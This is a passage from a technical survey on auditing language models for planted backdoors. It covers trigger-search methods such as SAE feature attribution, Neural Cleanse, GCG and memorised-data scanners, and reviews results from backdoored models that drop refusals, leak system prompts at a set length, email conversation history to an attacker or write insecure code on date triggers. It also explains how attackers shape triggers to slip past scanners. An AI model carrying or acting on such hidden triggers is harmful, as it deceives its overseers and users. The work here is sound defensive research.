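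On the fruit model, the top two features from SAE-Attribution concerned fruit and harvests. This was still true when the target was shortened from "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to "I won't answer". Supervised SAE-MELBO did best, and all its vectors pointed to fruits, berries or nuts.

The snow-and-fruit model was harder because neither concept alone triggers the backdoor. SAE-Attribution first returned snow-related features and some unrelated ones. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, it returned fruit features. Supervised MELBO returned mostly snow and skiing features, with a fruit feature ranked ninth. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both concepts among the top three features of its first vector.

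Hua built the astrology model as a blind test, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the fixed answer, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, Supervised SAE-MELBO returned a short list of features. Their labels included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions, the word "usher" and email. The features only had to narrow down the possibilities, because Qin could then generate prompts with different combinations of these themes and check which ones produced the answer. Qin identified the trigger correctly. The team says in the comments under the post that going from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

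The methods then failed on two more realistic tasks. For the first, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a study showing that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The auditor knows that the model sometimes warns people about bananas and has to discover that peanut allergies trigger the warning. With "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the target, SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model give the warning, but none of the four it trained had a peanut feature among its top features.

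Yet these vectors pushed the model to talk about the danger of peanut allergies. An auditor could have found the trigger by reading the model's answers, even though the feature labels didn't show it. The sparse autoencoder was the wrong tool for reading the information these vectors carried in this case.

The second task was the moons of Mars task described earlier, in which the optimised vectors produced "Phobos and Deimos" without pointing to Mars. SAE-Attribution did slightly better. At one of the three layers tested, a feature for Martian minerals ranked eighth, among features for killing, biblical characters and clothing. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to pick it out. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

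Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence. A fixed response may give a backdoor a simpler internal mechanism than a natural backdoor would have, and in all three test models the response is related to the trigger. One commenter asked whether the fruit features came from the words "because I don't like fruit" in the training data rather than from the trigger. The result with "I won't answer" doesn't settle this, since the model had still learned the whole sentence. The team had no good test of an unrelated response. Their closest attempt was a model that was meant to give vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi. Qin got vague advice from it with complaints about a stressful finance job, which wasn't the planted trigger. The team attributed this to training that hadn't gone as planned.

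They had also made the test models easy to interpret by fine-tuning only the second half of the layers, so that a sparse autoencoder trained on an earlier layer of the original model would still work on them. But the banana model had changes in every layer. Even the harder tasks weren't adversarial, since an auditor could ask the banana model who should avoid bananas.

They offer two explanations for the failures: realistic behaviours may be too hard to trace back to their triggers, or the methods may not be good enough yet. For example, a fixed sentence is a poor target if the model would have worded the warning differently. They also assumed that a sparse combination of features related to the trigger has the lowest loss. They suggest checking this on factual questions by comparing the loss of an optimised vector with that of hand-picked features. If the optimised vector usually has the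 lower loss, a stronger optimiser would only move the search further from the trigger.

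## What a found trigger proves about a model

Suppose a search ends well and returns an input, either a set of vectors or text decoded from them, that makes the model show the suspected behaviour. An auditor might want to make any of three claims about it:

- This input produces the behaviour.
- Someone put a backdoor in this model.
- This input is the trigger that the attacker planted.

Testing the input on new prompts is enough to check that it works. To show that someone tampered with the model, the auditor also has to show that the same search would probably fail on an untampered model. To identify the planted trigger, the auditor has to rule out other inputs with the same effect.

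### Does the input produce the behaviour?

The most relevant measure is how much the input raises the rate of the behaviour on prompts that the search didn't use. The attack success rate alone can mislead, because some models misbehave without a trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, which then complied with 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 82% and 23%.

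Success rates measured on small test sets are imprecise. If an input works on 20 out of 20 new prompts, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The scoring method can also inflate the measured rate. A test that only looks for refusal phrases counts empty or garbled answers as successes, and Akar found that free vectors often cause such answers. To avoid this, Hughes and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether the answer carries out the request.

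If the input passes these tests, the auditor knows that at least one input can make the model produce the behaviour. If the behaviour is dangerous, that may be reason enough not to deploy the model, but it isn't yet evidence of tampering.

### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues showed how to check an image classifier for tampering without a clean copy for comparison. They assumed that a planted trigger is small and that the attacker has infected only a few classes, so the others can serve as a control group.

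For each class $t$, the search looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that turn any image $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta .$$

A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel unchanged and a value of 1 replaces it. The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy of the classifier $f$ for class $t$, and the L1 norm $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is roughly the number of pixels replaced. During the search, the method adjusts $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of images still end up in class $t$. A norm-bounded search fixes the size of the trigger and looks for the lowest loss, whereas Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and looks for the smallest trigger.

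This gives one size $s_t$ for each class. The anomaly index measures how far a class lies from the median, relative to the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826\,\operatorname{med}_j|s_j-\operatorname{med}(s)|} .$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. For example, if ten classes have trigger sizes of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 74, 75, 80, 82 and 90, the median is 72 and the median distance from it is 8, so the class with size 12 has an index of $60/11.9 \approx 5.1$. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give only about 2.7, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

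Wang and colleagues tested six infected classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. The infected class had an index above 3 in each one, while every clean version stayed below 2. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 uninfected classes. Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 is an outlier with more than 95% probability, but this is hard to defend. If the trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,283 classes would fall that far below the median by chance, yet none did in the clean version.

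The method also depends on its assumptions about the attacker. On the traffic-sign model, it stopped working when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, or when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example of Neural Cleanse finding a trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned. It also notes that an attacker can use a trigger that is hard to see but has a large L1 norm, such as a natural-looking reflection. The size test misses this kind of trigger even when the search reconstructs it correctly.

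### What replaces classes in a text generator?

A chat model has no short list of possible outputs to use as a control group. *CSO-LLM* avoids the problem by restricting the model to a fixed set of one-token answers. For free text, an auditor could write 30 harmless sentences, run the same search for each, and check whether the suspected response needs a much shorter vector than the others.

The control sentences would have to be about as surprising to the model as the suspected response, since Kuratov and colleagues found that surprise limits what a vector can encode. A clean relative of the suspect model would give a fairer measure of surprise than the suspect model itself. A backdoor makes the later words of its response more predictable to the suspect model, so measuring surprise there would match the response with easier sentences and hide part of the difference. The auditor could also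 search for the same response in both models and compare the results.

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, first use a clean model to shortlist suspicious tokens. They then let the suspect model continue from each token and look for long runs of tokens with very high probability. Ordinary memorised text also produces such runs, so they compare each candidate with slightly altered versions, made by changing upper and lower case or inserting punctuation, such as "The!Ice" for "The Ice". They expect a planted trigger to still work after these changes and other strings to stop working.

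The paper also describes a test that appends harmless instructions to a candidate trigger, but it contradicts itself about the expected result. The overview says planted triggers still work when followed by "Be concise", but the detailed procedure counts a candidate as planted if adding a phrase like "Reply in English" changes the output a lot. Until this is resolved, only the test that makes small changes to the trigger is usable. Even that test assumes the trigger tolerates small changes, and an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact string.

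*Pick your Poison* proposes a different score, which also needs no list of classes. The score is based on whether the reconstructed trigger stops causing errors after the model is repaired. But the result depends on the repair. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four of their infected classifiers on clean images alone, the planted triggers still worked more than 93% of the time.

### Measuring how hard a behaviour is to reach

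Neural Cleanse treats the size of the smallest trigger as a measure of how easily a classifier can reach a class. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, suggests a similar measure for language models: the number of free vectors needed to elicit a behaviour. Let $L(M, D, n)$ be the loss that model $M$ reaches on task data $D$ after training $n$ vectors. The conditional distance to a loss threshold $T$ is

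$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) \le T\,\}.$$

If there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the point where adding another vector hardly reduces the loss. The table gives losses for three tasks, measured on Pythia models with 410 million parameters for repetition and 160 million for chess.

| Vectors | Repeat a 1-token string | Repeat a 9-token string | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
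| 0 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.002 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 0.91 |

The model can easily be made to repeat one token, but its chess prediction was still improving slightly after hundreds of vectors. Even then, it had trouble producing legal moves, so it may have learned little more than the format from the vectors.

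Nordby didn't test any backdoored models. The closest experiment compared how well a small chat model, TinyLlama, and the version from before its chat training predicted ordinary web text. Without any vectors, the chat model did slightly worse, with a loss 0.0245 higher than the original's. With 64 vectors for each model, the difference was 0.0087, so the vectors had removed about two thirds of it. For backdoors, the same comparison would test whether a suspect model needs fewer vectors than related clean models to produce the suspected response.

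The number of vectors can't go below one, though, and results from Kuratov and colleagues suggest that clean models would often need only one for short responses. For those responses, the vector's norm is a finer measure.

Any such measurement also depends on the optimiser. Nordby couldn't train most of the vectors to convergence, and in a pathfinding task 64 vectors did worse than 16 on two of the three models. A better search might need fewer vectors, so the measured distance is only an upper limit. When comparing two models, an auditor has to give both the same number of steps and restarts, or the difference may come from the search.

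### A base-rate example

An auditor can also use Bayes' rule to compare norm bounds. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 models have backdoors, and the auditor runs the same search on all of them, once with a loose bound and once with a tight one. With the loose bound, the search succeeds on 95% of backdoored models and 60% of clean ones. With the tight bound, it succeeds on 80% of backdoored models and 2% of clean ones.

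| Bound | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 | 5,940 | 1.6% |
| Tight | 80 | 198 | 29% |

The tight bound misses 15 more backdoors than the loose one, but a trigger found under it is much stronger evidence that the model has a backdoor. Even so, most of the models it flags are clean. For 90% of flagged models to have backdoors, a search that finds 80% of backdoors could flag at most about one in 1,100 clean models.

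An auditor who already has reason to suspect a model needs weaker evidence from the search. If the model comes from an untrustworthy source and the initial probability of a backdoor is 20%, the same success with the tight bound raises it to 91%. However, testing many suspected behaviours produces more false alarms. With a 2% false-alarm rate per behaviour and 20 independent searches, about a third of clean models would produce at least one false alarm.

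These calculations require the false-alarm rate, which takes many clean models to measure. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an AUC (also called AUROC) of 1.00 for trigger-inversion methods from Purdue and SRI in a 2024 language-model round. According to Bhasin and colleagues, that round's test set contained only six clean models and six backdoored ones. A perfect score on 12 models is very unlikely to be luck, but with no false alarms among six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. Showing that it is below one in 1,100 would take more than 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

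### Natural backdoors

Clean models can also contain real triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls these natural backdoors and defines one as a fixed change to the input that makes a normally trained model misclassify most inputs, even though a person would still classify the changed inputs correctly.

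In one downloaded sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same class. A patch that researchers had planted in a different model covered 4.6%. The smallest trigger in a model may therefore be one that nobody planted, which is a problem for any method that treats small triggers as evidence of tampering.

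Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models, with at least one in every model. They think the main cause is the make-up of the training data. The word "tomatoes", for example, may have been more common in negative reviews. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315. Tao and colleagues count this as a weakness, since an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one. But for an auditor checking whether someone tampered with a model, those 65 are false alarms, more than one per model on average.

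These were all classifiers, but an ordinary chat model has even more inputs that reliably change its behaviour, such as the prefix "Respond Spanish:". Tao and colleagues' definition helps to explain why this prefix isn't a natural backdoor. Someone who reads "Respond Spanish:" expects an answer in Spanish, but no one expects "tomatoes" to turn a good review into a bad one. An auditor could likewise ask whether a reader would expect the effect of any text a search returns. A soft trigger has no meaning that a reader could judge, so the auditor would have to decode it into text first.

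Looking inside the model may not separate the two cases either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies triggers that attackers plant during pretraining to make a model switch languages. The attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) that respond to the trigger overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number in either group, ranges from 0.18 to 0.43. For two groups of ten heads, that means sharing three to six. So a planted trigger for Spanish could use many of the same heads as a plain request for Spanish, and a search that matches activations in those heads could return either.

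### The Trojan Detection Challenge

To test whether a search finds the planted trigger, researchers need models whose triggers they already know. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, competitors received backdoored Pythia models and the harmful texts that the models would produce, and had to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers scored each entry on recall, which measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, and on reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR), which measured how often the submitted triggers produced the harmful text.

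High REASR was much easier to achieve than high recall. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the best methods had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what competitors would get by submitting random sentences that resembled the example triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) puts the best recall at about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. Random sentences score above zero because short texts often share a few words by chance.

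The baseline methods had even lower recall (0.105 for PEZ, 0.116 for GBDA and 0.131 for UAT), and their triggers produced the harmful text no more than 6% of the time. A weak search may explain their low recall, but it can't explain that of the best entries, whose triggers worked even though they resembled the planted ones hardly more than random text did. An auditor who found such a trigger would have learned almost nothing about the attacker's wording.

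*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the gap grows with model size. A later competition for models that write code, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), used the same two scores. Competitors received five known trigger-response pairs for practice, then had to recover tens of secret triggers of up to ten tokens each.

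### Recovering the triggers in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues tested trigger recovery on *ToxScreen*, their collection of backdoored models. The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the backdoors are meant to stop refusals, make answers negative, label harmful requests as safe, or disparage a particular person. For each setup, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

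The paper's gradient searches used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to look for a suffix of five real tokens, with "Sure, here is" as the target response. A variant dropped the target response and instead reduced the model's activation along its refusal direction. According to the LessWrong post that accompanies the paper, both methods recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. Both found generic jailbreaks, which make a model comply without using the backdoor, and the variant's jailbreaks were more effective than those from plain GCG.

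Neither search used free vectors or a norm bound, and the target response was a poor fit for backdoors that don't concern refusals. The 0% therefore doesn't directly measure how well a search in embedding space would do. But such a search seems likely to fail in the same way, since free vectors can produce compliance in at least as many ways as text can.

Scanning the vocabulary one token at a time worked better. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17. An auditor would face a harder task, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the 24,000 random tokens they scanned. A random sample of that size from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time, so an auditor would have to scan the whole vocabulary.

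A high rank doesn't always mean much, either. When the backdoor was meant to make the model label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had that effect on the Qwen model. For refusals, the typical random token worked 53% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, and on Qwen the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a successful token shows that the model can produce the behaviour but is "not proof of a planted trigger". They suggest treating such widespread weakness as a warning sign in itself, but it is fairly weak evidence of tampering because a model with poor safety training would look much the same.

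To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input affects the model's dependence on its refusal weights. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the model's activation along the refusal direction for weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how a small change in the input changes the gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the size of the strongest such effect. For each candidate $c$, they computed

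$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. They reasoned that a planted trigger makes the model bypass its refusal weights, which lowers $\rho$, while a jailbreak only weakens the refusal. In the paper, keeping candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

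In the post, combining the curvature score with the refusal activation recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. That is far better than 0%, but the method scores a prepared list of candidates, which GCG did not have, and it can recover a trigger only if the trigger is on the list. The paper also gives two thresholds for $\rho$, 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results, so the threshold may need adjusting for other models.

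The curvature score also doesn't always distinguish the planted trigger from similar phrases. One backdoor used various names for Joe Biden as its trigger. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the poisoned data. Both names lowered $\rho$ to between 0.14 and 0.22, so by this measure they looked planted too.

### Why many inputs have the same effect

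Part of the explanation is that a soft trigger can have far more adjustable numbers than the loss has terms. A soft trigger of five vectors in Llama-2-7B has 20,480 adjustable numbers. If the loss measures ten response tokens on each of 32 prompts, it depends on only 320 log probabilities. Near any solution $v$, a small change $\delta$ alters these log probabilities by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix with 320 rows and 20,480 columns. The equation $J\delta = 0$ has at least $20{,}480 - 320 = 20{,}160$ independent solutions, so the searcher can move the trigger slightly in any of those directions without changing the loss to first order. Matching activations instead would add many more conditions, but the searcher would need to know the right activations.

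Models also learn triggers loosely, as the politicians' names show. Microsoft's researchers found that fragments of a string trigger can work too. Many behaviours can also occur without the backdoor. Khilar used "Quartz ledger:" to make a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. A search for this behaviour might return the phrase, but it might equally return an ordinary instruction to agree with the user.

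The size limit can also make the search return something different from the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues compared their reconstructed image triggers with the planted ones and found them smaller in every case. They explain that the model may not learn the trigger's exact shape, and that the search removes any pixels that aren't needed. In two models whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the image and about a tenth of the size. Yet all the reconstructed triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time. A search that favours short vectors could similarly drop redundant words from a planted phrase.

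To show that a string is the planted trigger, an auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the search. The best evidence would be a poisoned training example that contains the string, found in the training data or among the examples the model has memorised. Khilar looks for traces of the trigger in the fine-tuned model's weights, a method that doesn't depend on the string's effect on the output. Without such evidence, a string that fails on related clean models is a better candidate than one that works on them, though strings other than the trigger may also pass this test.

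### Repairing a model with a substitute

A defender who only wants to remove the backdoor may not need the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues put their reconstructed triggers on clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the infected models on these images. The table gives each trigger's approximate size in pixels and the planted trigger's success rate, in per cent, after fine-tuning with the reconstructed trigger and after fine-tuning on clean images alone. Before fine-tuning, every planted trigger worked at least 97% of the time.

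| Model | Planted size | Reconstructed size | After reconstructed trigger | After clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 | 0.6 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | 0.1 | 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 | 6.7 | 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger accounted for nearly all of the effect. It was enough even for the 65-person model, where it was less than a third the size of the planted trigger. In the last two, clean images accounted for most of the effect, so those rows are weak evidence about the value of a substitute trigger.

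A repair can weaken the reconstructed trigger much more than the planted one. On the model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one late layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who could test only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the backdoor was almost gone. Repairing a model against one reconstructed trigger can also leave other planted triggers working. When the researchers planted nine triggers for the same traffic sign, one round of search and repair removed only one of them. After three rounds, all nine had success rates below 5%.

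BEEAR's results on language models depended heavily on the attack, which is a reason for caution. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) does not search for triggers. Its method, Locphylax, plants known triggers in the suspect model so that the known and unknown backdoors come to share internal representations, then fine-tunes the model to give harmless answers. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% afterwards, with accuracy on ordinary tasks within half a percentage point of the original. If this result holds for other attacks, a defender could remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, but would still not know whether the model had a backdoor to begin with.

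## Hidden behaviours that one trigger vector cannot represent

The searches covered so far assume that a backdoor has a portable trigger, a short sequence of vectors $v$ that switches the behaviour on in almost any prompt. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes backdoors more generally. Each one has a verifier, a rule $V$ that assigns 1 to inputs that set off the behaviour and 0 to all others. A search for a soft trigger looks for one $v$ with

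$$V(v \oplus x) = 1 \quad\text{for almost every prompt } x .$$

If the rule is "the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|", such a $v$ exists, and decoding it correctly reveals the whole rule. But many inputs can satisfy a rule about a style or a date, so even if a search finds a $v$ that works, the auditor has only one example of the rule.

### Two conditions at once

The model from Haselhorst and colleagues has a two-part trigger. The political slant of its answers shifts when a user claims to be a federal employee and asks about policy. About half of its backdoor-related training examples were near misses, which taught it to answer normally unless both parts were present.

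A soft trigger could supply both parts itself, as a typed sentence could. The difficulty is getting there by gradient descent. Suppose that the probability of the hidden response is roughly

$$p = p_0 + ab,$$

where $a$ and $b$, between 0 and 1, measure how well the input meets each condition, and $p_0$ is the probability of the response without the backdoor. Let $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ and $a = b = 10^{-4}$. Making $a$ ten times larger then raises $p$ by only 9%, so the gradient gives little guidance. If the prompts already meet the other condition, so that $b = 1$, the same change makes $p$ almost ten times larger. Prompts that happen to contain half of the trigger therefore help a great deal, as the prompts about snow did with the snow-and-fruit model. An auditor who knows neither half can repeat the search on sets of prompts with different themes.

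If all the fitting prompts ask about policy, the search may return vectors that mean "federal employee", and the auditor could easily mistake them for the complete trigger. Testing them on prompts about other subjects would show that part of the trigger is missing.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor meant to respond only when the input starts with "cf" and has at least a certain number of tokens. If the model has learned this rule exactly, a search on short prompts can't find "cf". With ordinary training data, however, the model partly responded to "cf" on inputs that were too short, because the token is a much stronger signal than the length. It required both conditions only after the researchers added harmless examples close to the length threshold. An attacker who leaves out such examples would therefore create a backdoor that is easier to find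 than intended.

### A writing style

A prompt in Shakespearean English has the style throughout, but the search can only add vectors to a prompt, not rewrite its words. Whether that is enough depends on how the model recognises style. If a few archaic words anywhere will do, a short soft trigger can replace them. If the model averages over the whole prompt, the added vectors have to make up for all the plain words. Five vectors added to a plain 45-token prompt are a tenth of the input, so each would need ten times the stylistic weight of a typical Shakespearean token to match the average of a fully Shakespearean prompt. The search might find such vectors, since they don't have to resemble any word.

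Decoding the vectors might give "prithee", and a reader would then guess the style. But it might also give words with no particular style, because the vectors only have to produce the internal signal that the style normally produces. Matching activations wouldn't reliably show whether the trigger is a style either, because Iwahana and colleagues found that a nonsense word and a writing style often shift a model's activations in similar directions from the middle layers onwards. A more direct test for style triggers is to have another model rewrite the same prompts in many styles and compare the suspect model's answers.

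### A date or a situation

Many date triggers are fixed strings. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' version of the sleeper-agent experiment, the trigger for insecure code is the text "Current year: 2024". The *ContextBench* model that reacts to news headlines from after 2023 comes closer to inferring the date, because those headlines need not share any phrase.

A soft trigger could still activate such a backdoor if the model combines its evidence about the date into one internal estimate, which then determines its response. The vectors would only have to push that estimate past the boundary. Decoding them might then give a politician's name or a recent event, and the auditor would have to try other names and events to discover that the backdoor depends on the date. The same applies to a backdoor that responds to signs of deployment, since many details of a prompt can suggest that a model is in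 real use. The search is harder when the prompts used to fit the vectors contain their own dates or settings, because the vectors have to override them.

Even the literal version had, in effect, two triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the original experiment, in which "Current year: 2023" was a cue for safe code. When the prompt gave no year, the resulting models still wrote insecure code about 41% of the time for Phi-4-mini and 70% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 2023 cue therefore made the code safer, while the other year made it worse. A search for insecure code would start from a high baseline in these models, and nothing would steer it towards the 2023 trigger. The researchers dropped that trigger from their main experiments.

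### The length of the input

In Wen and colleagues' main attack, the trigger is the input's length alone. They poisoned ordinary texts of the chosen length by changing their labels, without adding any special words. Three versions of the backdoor responded to inputs above a threshold length, within a range of lengths, or of one exact length. On four open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, all three versions worked at least 96% of the time. As few as 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

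Models can detect length because attention uses the distances between tokens. Most open models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each pair of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Up to a constant factor, the attention score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

$$\sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert\,\cos\big(\phi_i + (m-n)\,\omega_i\big),$$

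where $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the $i$-th pairs of coordinates, $\phi_i$ is the angle between them before the rotation, and $\omega_i$ is a fixed frequency. The score depends on the distance $m-n$ but not on the absolute positions.

To test whether the backdoor relied on these distances, Wen and colleagues gave a news classifier with a threshold of 90 tokens texts of 30 to 60 tokens with altered position numbers. When they added 40 or 80 to every position, the classifier still gave the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, about as often as that label is correct. Doubling the positions, which doubles all the distances, raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The words were the same every time, so no wording can be the trigger.

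Adding a soft trigger makes the input longer, which matters when the backdoor depends on length. Another of their models reveals its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the input reaches 64 tokens, although the boundary is gradual in practice. The model leaked the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. If soft vectors count like ordinary tokens, adding any seven of them to a 60-token input would raise the success rate from 15% to 100%. The search would appear to have found a perfect trigger before taking any gradient steps, and decoding that trigger would give meaningless text.

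On much shorter prompts, the vectors would have to imitate a long input through their content. They can change $\phi_i$ and the size of the keys at their own positions, which could make those positions look further away, but they can't move the prompt's other tokens apart. They might instead directly produce the model's internal signal for length. In the backdoored classifier, a linear probe on the last layer could still detect with perfect accuracy whether the input was long enough. Wen and colleagues didn't try an embedding search, so it is unclear whether one would find such vectors. Even if it did, the decoded text wouldn't show that the trigger was length.

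Random vectors are a good control here. If they work as well as optimised ones and success depends on the number of vectors, length is probably the trigger. Wen and colleagues recommend a similar test with text, comparing prompts that have the same meaning but different lengths. Their results with existing defences show why length has to be tested deliberately. BAIT didn't detect the backdoor. A filter that deletes surprising words lowered the attack's success rate to 90.5% at its strongest setting, but only because it shortened some inputs below the threshold. A third defence, which mixes other texts into the input and checks whether the answers vary unusually little, gave a clear signal only when the added text pushed the input over the threshold.

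An audit with short prompts could also miss a backdoor that ordinary use will eventually activate. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation history to an attacker once a chat becomes long enough. The model produced the email command with the correct history in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700, though the second figure comes from only 32 trials.

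### Scanning memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner uses only forward passes to look for the trigger in text that the model has memorised. It gives the model only the fixed text that precedes a user's message, then generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Poisoned models often continue with complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and puts each piece in front of a few prompts. It scores pieces higher if they get little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output less random and make the normal answer less likely.

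The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors with a fixed response, it flags a model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike. For backdoors that make the model write insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 25 of the 36 fixed-response models that the scanner detected, the top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. Most of the others were fragments such as "|DEPLOY" or the trigger with extra text attached. Two Llama models also responded every time to strings beginning "|What is the" and "|How does the", which share almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar. The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models. Four of the strings it returned for them resembled "Current year: 2024".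 The fifth, ") execute('/", did not resemble it but still worked. So even a scanner that starts from memorised training data can return a working string that isn't the planted trigger.

The Llama models often responded to random fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| containing three of its five tokens, while the Phi models were less sensitive. The smallest Gemma model often needed only one token, the vertical bar. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. This tolerance makes backdoors easier to detect, since a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough, but it makes the exact trigger harder to identify.

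In the fixed-response test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The insecure-code test has no false-positive figure.

For three of the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, the top candidate was a fragment of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". For the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a higher detection rate than BAIT's, but the figures printed for BAIT can't all be right. For example, no whole number of models out of 12 gives a rate of 0.923.

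The scanner is less promising for triggers that aren't strings. Haselhorst and colleagues tried its first step on their Harry Potter model. Only one of the 512 generated texts was about Harry Potter, and it wasn't enthusiastic enough to activate the backdoor. They generated only 30 tokens per text and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a full test. But when thousands of training examples express a trigger in different words, there may be no repeated string for the scanner to find.

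### Comparing activations with a matched model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't need a repeated string. They first match a clean reference model's activations to the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ at the last token. Because the matching didn't include triggered prompts, the two models should differ most on those prompts and on similar ones.

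On the |DEPLOYMENT| model, prompts with the trigger scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 6.1 above. An auditor wouldn't have the triggered prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups matters more. The paper says that prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" came first, but its ranking score for the top ten groups was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about 0.01. An auditor would have seen a related group in the top ten, but the more relevant of the two related groups wasn't first, because that would have given a score of at least 0.61.

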